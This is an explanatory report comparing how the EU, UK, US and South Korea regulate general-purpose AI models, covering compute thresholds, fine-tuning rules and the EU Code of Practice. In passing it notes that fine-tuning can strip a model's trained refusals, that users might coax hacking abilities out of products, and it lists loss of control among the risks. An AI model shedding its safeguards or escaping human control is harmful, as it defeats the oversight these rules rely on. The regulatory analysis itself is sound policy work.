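# How the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea regulate general-purpose AI

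## What general-purpose AI is, and three ways to regulate it

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, writing software, summarising medical notes and sorting job applications. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies make such models, and thousands of others build products on top of them. Governments disagree about how to regulate the companies that make the models. The European Union and South Korea have passed statutes. The United Kingdom relies on general principles and on testing by agreement. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, but some states, including California, have written their own laws.

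### Models, products and the companies behind them

A model is stored as a large file of numbers. During training, a computer processes large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs fit the data better. Older machine learning produced a separate model for each task. According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), every new task needed its own labelled dataset, and models performed poorly on data from new sources. For example, one model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did much worse on similar scans from another. In the 2010s developers learned to adapt an existing model to a new task instead of starting again. Since about 2020 they have trained models on so much data that a single model can serve a very wide range of uses.

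Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, but it excludes models still in research or prototyping until they reach the market.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an "AI system". Most people, for example, used the model GPT-4 through the system ChatGPT. A developer can simultaneously offer the same model through its own app, through a paid connection that other companies' software uses (an API), and as a download that anyone can run and modify.

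Several companies may therefore be involved between a model's training and its effect on people. The developer trains the model and makes it available. A product maker, which the Act calls a "downstream provider", builds it into a system. The deployer uses that system in its own work, for example to screen job applicants with software it has bought. EU law uses "provider" for both the developer of a model and the maker of a system. A company can hold more than one role. A bank that builds a loan-scoring system and uses it in the EU under its own name is both provider and deployer, because the Act counts supply "for own use" as putting a system into service.

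South Korea's law covers "AI development business operators" and "AI utilization business operators", neither of which matches the EU's provider or deployer, as the law firm Cooley (2026) points out. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives the example of a company that develops a hiring tool, another that resells it, an employer that uses it, and a person who applies for a job. In the EU, the employer is a deployer with duties towards the applicant. Under the Korean ministry's guidelines, the employer is a "user", whom the developer and the reseller must protect, and most of the law's duties do not extend to the applicant.

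The bank is an even harder case. According to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, a ZDNet Korea article by 김 (2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned at a Seoul seminar in November 2026 that a lender which scores loans with its own AI could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so is neither kind of operator. Kang said the law should rule out this argument, but did not say it would succeed. If it did, the bank might not even have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them.

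Several laws also single out the largest models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one calculation (an addition, say) on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work, as kilowatt-hours do, and not a speed. For language models engineers commonly estimate it as

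C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the file) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is a rule of thumb: about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 17 days.

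Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, and because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, as Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI* noted in early 2024. But it is only a proxy for capability, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. The EU presumes systemic risk (its term for large-scale harm arising from the most advanced models) above 10²⁵ FLOP, while South Korea's threshold is ten times higher.

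### One model, three uses

Suppose a developer releases one model and three companies build products on it: a tool that ranks job applicants, a coding assistant, and an app that answers patients' questions. Rules that cover each use separately treat these as three unrelated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery as high-risk. An ordinary coding assistant is not in any high-risk category. The medical app's classification depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its maker specifies in instructions and sales material. An app sold for diagnosis may well count as a medical device, while a general chatbot that people happen to ask about chest pain may not. South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, as translated by CSET, likewise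 includes employment decisions, health care and medical devices in its list of "high-impact" uses, but not programming.

Suppose the model learned from its training data to give less weight to women's accounts of themselves than to men's. The hiring tool then ranks women unfairly, and the medical app dismisses their symptoms. To the two makers, these look like unrelated bugs. Each can patch its own product with filters or instructions, but neither can inspect the training data or retrain the model, and neither has any reason to tell the other. The next company to build on the model will inherit the same fault.

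Some risks are not tied to a particular product. If a model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, all three products built on it have that ability, and a determined user might coax it out of any of them, including the medical app. None of the makers intended that use, so a rule based on intended purpose does not cover it. Thieves who copied the model file would have the ability without any product. Gstrein and colleagues point out that the AI Act sorts applications into risk categories by purpose, but a general-purpose model is by definition not limited to one purpose. EU lawmakers responded to this problem by also putting duties on the model's developer, including a duty to give product makers the information they need.

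There is a reasonable case against going further in that direction. Park argues that a single set of rules for all uses tends to over-regulate and duplicate existing law, because AI harms differ from field to field and often cannot be separated from harms that each field's law already covers. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the South Korean government to apply its high-impact duties to finished systems rather than models. This is persuasive for the hiring tool, because the employer chooses the cut-off score and decides whether a human reads the rejected applications, and the developer sees neither decision. It is much less persuasive for the hacking ability, which exists whatever the employer does. Rules on models therefore work better alongside rules on uses than in place of them.

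In the EU the two sets of rules also now start to apply at different times. An amending package, the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In December 2026 the model's developer already answers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such companies, while the maker of the hiring tool has another year before the high-risk duties apply.

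### Three approaches

The ways of regulating developers differ in where the duty comes from, how precisely it is stated, and what happens to a developer that breaches it.

Under a **statutory approach**, legislation creates duties and a public body can enforce them. These duties vary in how precise and binding they are. South Korea's statute requires operators of high-impact AI to draw up a risk management plan, but only to "endeavor" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Penalties also vary widely. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000.

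A **principles-based approach** starts from general aims, such as safety or fairness, which existing regulators pursue under the powers they already have. The UK government wrote in its 2023 white paper, "We will not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies." The principles carry no penalties of their own, so any sanction comes from older law. In the example above, British equality and data protection law applies to the hiring tool, and the medicines regulator has powers over the app if it counts as a medical device. Neither the coding assistant nor the model has an obvious regulator of its own.

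Under a **voluntary approach**, a developer's duties come from its own promises or from agreements it may decline or leave. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed safety and security commitments drawn up by the White House. Voluntary commitments can be more precise than a statute when a company writes them, because it knows its own systems. A company that breaks a commitment may lose customers, staff or the trust of officials, but it faces no legal penalty for the breach itself.

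Some scholars would not call all of this regulation. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws, uses the word only for enforceable rules, arguing that people who mistake guidelines for law will overestimate their protection. It therefore leaves the UK out of its comparison. The worry is fair, but the narrow definition leaves out older laws that British regulators can enforce against AI products. A document can also be binding without being a statute. The taxonomy includes President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Congress never voted on, because the order compelled developers to report on their largest training runs.

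### Two mixed cases

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary compliance mechanism that gives developers practical guidance on how to fulfil duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can choose not to sign the code, but the duties bind every developer within their scope. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected them either to have signed the code or to be meeting the substance of its three chapters in another way.

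The answers to the three questions show that this arrangement is statutory, with a voluntary part. The duty comes from the statute, the code makes it more precise, and the fines apply to breaches of the statute. A developer that leaves the code still has the same duties and loses only a convenient way to show that it complies.

No US federal statute obliges a developer to publish a promise about safety testing, but a misleading promise to consumers can violate section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission's long-standing test is whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices. In the best-known precedent, the Commission accused Facebook in 2011 of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled, and in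 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of the settlement order.

A developer that tells its customers it tests every model for some danger, and then releases one untested, could face the same kind of case. But the offence would be the false statement, not the missing test, so a developer that openly dropped the promise before its next release would have deceived nobody about that release. It is also doubtful that a passage deep in a technical policy document, which few customers read, would meet the legal requirement of mattering to their choices. Consumer law can penalise a developer for breaking its promise while the promise stands, but the developer still chooses whether to make the promise and how precise to make it.

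### The four jurisdictions in December 2026

In 2021, the European Commission proposed rules for AI products with an intended purpose, and South Korean lawmakers introduced their first AI bill. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and EU lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models before the AI Act became law in 2024. In 2023, the UK published its white paper and President Biden signed his executive order. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day before South Korea enacted its statute. The Korean law and California's both took effect in January 2026. The EU's duties for developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

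| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Responsible body | Legal force on developers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | AI Office | Binding, with fines | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea | Framework Act on AI, also called the AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | Binding, with a one-year grace period for fines | 22 January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | White paper principles; testing agreements | Existing sector regulators; the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but is not a regulator | Principles and agreements not binding; older sector law is | No start date; white paper published in 2023 |
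| United States, federal | Testing agreements; executive order of June 2026 | CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre | Voluntary | No statute in force |
| United States, states | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the leading example | California attorney general | Binding, with civil penalties | 1 January 2026 |

The United States has two rows because federal and California policy differ. A developer may decline a federal request to test its model before release, but it must comply with California's law if it meets the state's criteria. That could change if Congress passes a statute that displaces state law, known as pre-emption.

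## Which models the rules cover

A developer has duties under these laws only if its model, and sometimes its company, meets certain criteria. The EU, South Korea, California and New York all include training compute in their criteria, but their thresholds and other conditions differ. The United Kingdom has no threshold because it has no statute on general-purpose models. The US federal government uses a classified test to identify the "covered frontier models" it asks to examine.

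### The tests in law

The EU regulates general-purpose models at two levels, and the lower one covers models of quite modest size. The Act's definition sets no numerical threshold, so the Commission supplied one in guidelines of July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only indicative, so the definition can exclude a model above it that does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and include a model below it that has a wide range of abilities. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind the courts.

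The Commission's draft had suggested 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The final figure is still low. The eight example models in the guidelines have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and used between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

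The upper level covers models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the legal test is capability and compute is evidence of it, a model trained with less compute may still belong to the upper level.

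A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, it may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even if the developer makes this argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it tells the developer.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must weigh, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many users it has. Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex includes a presumption that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there.

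South Korea uses a compute threshold to help identify what the government calls high-performance AI. Cooley gives the threshold as at least 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists two more conditions: the system must use cutting-edge technology, and its risks must be capable of significantly affecting users' safety and fundamental rights. A system must meet all three conditions. The details are in an enforcement decree and a ministry notice, so the government can revise them without a new statute. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes drafts of both. The "high-impact" category depends on how a system is used and has no compute threshold. A system can be in both categories and carry both sets of duties, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

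California's law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (its term for a broadly trained, adaptable model) that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train. Counting integer operations closes a loophole, because some chips can do part of the work in whole-number arithmetic. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of such a model, according to National Law Review. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue tests. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

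### Three models worked through

The estimate C ≈ 6 × N × D, with N for parameters and D for training tokens, is enough to sort most models. Take three:

- 6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- 6 × (500 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

| Model | Training compute | European Union | South Korea | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
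| 10 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²³ | General-purpose model | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| 100 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to have systemic risk | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| 500 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Presumed to have systemic risk | High-performance AI, if it meets the other two conditions | Frontier model; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue |

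The middle model is only 20 percent over the EU's threshold. If its developer had stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the training compute would have been 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and the presumption would not apply, although the two versions would probably perform almost equally well.

A model's total also depends on its design. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters in use. If the largest model in the table used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10²⁵. It would then no longer meet the Korean and American tests, even though its file would be the same size.

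### Modified and freely released models

Most companies that work with general-purpose models adapt someone else's, usually by fine-tuning. This means continuing the model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's discharge letters. If every fine-tuned copy counted as a new model, thousands of firms would become providers under EU law.

The Commission's guidelines therefore treat the modifier as a provider only if the change is significant, and they use one-third of the original training compute as the indicator of significance. For the middle model in the table, a third is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A firm that fine-tunes that model on 10 billion tokens uses about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one two-thousandth of the original compute. It would need nearly 7 trillion tokens to reach a third. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach that threshold, according to *European Commission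 publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A firm that does reach it must document only its own changes and new training data.

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the modifier may not be able to calculate a third of it. In that case, if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

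The one-third rule protects small firms well but is a poor measure of danger. Someone can remove a model's trained refusals with far less fine-tuning than the threshold, and so without becoming a provider. The original developer remains a provider.

California counts training compute differently. Its statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification in the total. Read literally, this rule might make a start-up a frontier developer if it lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model. The revenue test would still exempt it from the heaviest duties.

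The EU also exempts developers of some openly released models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, writing documentation for product makers and, if they are based abroad, appointing an EU representative. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, and its licence must let anyone use, modify and pass on the model without payment. A research-only licence would not qualify. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models with systemic risk cannot be exempt, so an open release could help the developer of the smallest model in the table, but not the developers of the other two. The Korean and Californian compute tests apply equally to open and closed models.

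### The argument for counting operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the most developed case for using training compute as a proxy for potential harm when deciding which models to regulate. It argues that developers can measure compute before release, that compute tracks capability and so the potential for damage, and that a high threshold leaves small firms alone because large training runs are expensive. If all three premises hold, a compute threshold identifies early which models deserve scrutiny and places little burden on everyone else.

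The premise about measurement is the strongest. A developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens before training starts, and it pays for the chips, so it almost certainly knows if a run will come near 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In The Stack's article *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said companies should find the 10²³ test fairly easy to apply.

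But the simple formula covers only the first stage, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers increasingly follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and further training strengthens whatever led to good scores. When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by the research group Epoch AI, so ignoring the rest did little harm. Later stages can now use a great deal of compute, and Epoch AI says regulatory frameworks often fail to account for them. This criticism applies less to the EU and California than to Biden's revoked order, because the EU Act's Recital 111 counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and California's statute names reinforcement learning. Developers can still calculate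 the total, but they have to add up many runs and may not know the result until shortly before release.

The argument for compute thresholds has weakened most on capability, because better training methods get more out of the same compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models tested on different benchmarks onto a single scale and estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a higher level of capability every year, and models as capable as those it first covered can soon be trained with too little compute to reach it.

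Reinforcement learning may also have changed the relationship between training compute and capability. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the organisation's combined capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove the cause, but it is consistent with the view that an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add a different amount of capability from one spent on pre-training, although the legal count treats the two as equal.

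Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on examples produced by a large "teacher", is a harder problem. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model in the table generates 2 trillion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter student. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the student takes 1.2 × 10²³. Even if a law counts both, the total is only 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total excludes the teacher's own training, which gave the examples their value. As interpreted by Technology's Legal Edge, the EU guidelines reduce this problem by keeping a developer's smaller variants of a covered model within the rules, but this doesn't help much when another company makes the student. The New York legislature's original bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if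 the training cost more than $5 million.

None of the training thresholds counts the compute that a model uses after release. An agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) can try more approaches and check more of its work if its operator pays for more compute. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on this spending changed the measured capability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. Compute used after release would be difficult to include in a threshold because the operator decides how much to spend, sometimes long after the developer has filed its paperwork.

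Whether the rules exclude small firms depends heavily on which threshold applies. Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The three models in the table would cost about $170,000, $17 million and $170 million to train. A university laboratory could afford the cheapest, but only a well-funded company could afford the most expensive. The Korean and American thresholds therefore exclude small firms for now.

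That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But algorithmic progress would justify lowering the threshold, because models need less compute to reach the same capability, so a single threshold cannot both track capability and spare small firms.

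### What Anthropic's figures change

The best recent evidence on this comes from Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stated that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes reinforcement learning, according to a social media clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

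In South Korea, a system trained with less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations does not count as high-performance AI, however capable it is, because the compute condition is compulsory. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore fall outside that category, though a product built on one may still be high-impact because of its use.

In California the effect is smaller, because a company needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer. "Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter replying to backslashN guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. If so, Anthropic is covered, but duties tied to each new frontier model would not apply to its smaller models, which may include some that were among the best in the world when they came out.

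The EU's thresholds hold up better. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP can still be well over 10²⁵, and a frontier model that fell below 10²⁵ would almost by definition have high-impact capabilities. The 10²³ threshold is hardly affected.

The figures undermine the assumption that a model below 10²⁶ must be some way behind the frontier, which two legislatures and the Korean government had built into their rules. Compute still matters. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company with Anthropic's methods and ten times the compute would presumably train a better model. The figures also don't imply that a small firm could match Claude on a small budget, because the legal count excludes the many experiments through which a developer discovers its methods and covers only the work that goes into a given model.

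### Other ways to draw the line

Critics of compute thresholds often want regulators to look at what a model does instead. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, calls the Korean thresholds blunt and recommends oversight based on performance. Capability tests would deal with both algorithmic progress and distillation, because they measure a model's abilities regardless of how it acquired them. But developers can run them only after a model has been built, and the results depend on how hard the tester tries, as AISI's work on computing limits shows. A developer that wanted to avoid coverage would therefore have a reason to test less thoroughly. Tests also become less useful over time. Ho and colleagues observe that most benchmarks saturate within months or years, meaning that the leading models all score near the top.

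Pre-training loss is somewhere between a measure of compute and a measure of capability. It measures how badly a raw model predicts text, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use it to set limits on their own progress, and Kaplan's article is a reply. Neither proposed using it to decide which models a law covers. For that purpose, it would reflect improvements in pre-training methods, which a compute count misses, but as Kaplan points out, it would not reflect reinforcement learning.

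Company size is easy to audit and hard to disguise, especially when the law counts affiliates. Revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to danger because a laboratory with billions in investment and no product yet may have almost no revenue. A spending threshold avoids this problem. A Michigan bill would drop compute as a criterion and cover any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The think tank worries that five or ten states might each choose a different definition.

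The number of users is a sensible measure for harms that grow with reach, such as a bias that affects every applicant. It makes less sense for hacking or weapons, where one user may be enough to cause serious harm. The number is also zero until release, and nobody can count the users of a model that people download and run on their own machines.

Designation by an authority can take all of these into account and can cover a model that no fixed threshold would. But it leaves developers uncertain and places a heavy burden on officials, who must learn about the model, decide whether to designate it, and perhaps defend the decision in court. It is also slow, which matters when a new model may be overtaken within months.

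The threshold could also move. Kumar and Manning looked at a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a workload an agency could plan for. But developers would not know their obligations without knowing their rivals' training compute. The rule would also miss an efficient model of the kind Kaplan describes if someone else had trained a far larger one.

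Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler call compute a first filter, which regulators can use to choose which models to examine more closely. That closer examination should then determine what a developer must do. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. On this view, a crude proxy is acceptable because regulators can correct its mistakes later.

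The reply is a good one where the law allows the correction in both directions, removing some models and adding others. The EU lets a developer argue that its model should not be covered, and lets the Commission add a smaller model. South Korea and California add conditions to the compute test, but those can only remove models that have already crossed 10²⁶ operations. Neither can cover a dangerous model below that threshold unless the threshold itself is changed. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must make its first yearly recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, but the legislature is free to ignore them. In November 2026, a report announced by the Governor of California in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) went further and recommended baseline standards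 for all AI companies.

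## The European Union: legal duties detailed by a code of practice

Every developer of a general-purpose model has duties under Article 53 of the AI Act, and developers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. Both articles are short and general, so most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security covers Article 55.

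### Duties of every developer

Article 53 first requires a developer to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI to the Act lists the contents, which include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training method, training compute and energy consumption. The developer must give the documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request, but doesn't have to publish it.

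The developer must also give product makers enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. For the company behind the hiring tool described earlier, this information includes the type and origin of the training data. The company might learn that most of the data came from English-language web pages and decide to test how the tool treats applicants who write differently. But it has no right to the data itself and can't make the developer retrain the model. If the developer withholds the information, the company can complain through a channel the AI Office has opened for such cases, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

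The third duty concerns copyright. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the copyright holder has opted out. A developer must have a policy for complying with that law, including a way to find and respect opt-outs. Signatories of the code promise not to get round paywalls and to make their web crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists pages that crawlers should not visit.

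Finally, the developer must publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. The template requires the developer to name large public datasets and list the web domains it scraped most heavily. A newspaper publisher can therefore check whether a developer took a lot of text from its site, but can't find out which articles were copied, information it would probably want before suing.

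These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law-firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor.

### Additional duties for models with systemic risk

Under the Act's definition, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale through products that companies build on the model.

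The word "specific" narrows the definition considerably. A bias against women in the hiring tool could do serious harm, but much weaker models have the same fault, so a developer could argue that it is not a systemic risk. The ability to break into well-defended computer networks fits the definition much better. The European Commission's examples include cyberattacks, models that escape human control, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological or nuclear dangers.

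Article 55 requires the developer to do four things:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack

The article requires developers to evaluate models using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, and to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity. It does not specify which tests to run or which result should stop a release.

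### How the code turns Article 55 into steps

The code's safety and security chapter covers the first of those questions in some detail but leaves much of the second to the developer. A signatory first writes a safety framework, which is its general policy on severe risks, and sends it to the AI Office. It then applies the framework to each model. For a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the process runs roughly as follows.

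1. **Identify the risk.** Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. The developer describes how the harm could happen. For instance, a criminal with little training might use the model to shut down a hospital's network.
2. **Analyse it.** The developer tests the model, perhaps on a replica of such a network. It combines the results with other evidence, such as records of past attacks, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
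3. **Compare it with a stated acceptance level.** The framework defines tiers of risk, usually by capability. A lower tier might be "helps an expert work faster" and a higher one "completes an attack without help". The developer has to say which tiers it accepts and why, and leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model.
4. **Mitigate.** If the risk is too high, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its use, or limit access to vetted customers. It then repeats the analysis. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must not release the model.
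5. **Report to the AI Office.** The developer sends a model report that sets out the evidence and justifies the decision to release. It keeps monitoring the model afterwards and updates the report when something important changes.

The developer must send the report by the time the model reaches the EU market, though the AI Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the developer sends an interim version. The report is not an application for permission, so officials may receive the developer's reasons on the day customers get the model.

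The third step is the weakest, because the developer sets its own acceptance level. Two companies could get the same test result, make opposite decisions about release, and both comply with the code. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification, but it has no official figure to compare the developer's level with, partly because nobody has a reliable way to turn a score on a hacking test into a probability of real attacks.

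The code also requires signatories to allocate responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a typical company, a board committee might oversee the risk, the executive in charge of the model might own it, a separate risk team might advise and monitor, and internal auditors might check the others' work. The signatory must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

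### What signing changes

A developer of a model with systemic risk may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following such a standard will create a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities will start by assuming that the developer has met the duties the standard covers. The preamble to the omnibus amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that the code creates no such presumption, so the authorities could still find that a developer who follows the code has broken the Act.

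The benefits of signing are therefore mostly practical. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" in its guidelines, whereas other developers can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

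A developer that doesn't sign the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the words of activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with the code's and explain the differences.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the code, according to Soares. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, so it needs another way to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta had not signed any part of the code by July 2026. Its head of global affairs said in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

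### Developers based outside the EU

The duties bind any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Unless the open-source exemption applies, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before it puts a model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy, and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative believes that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

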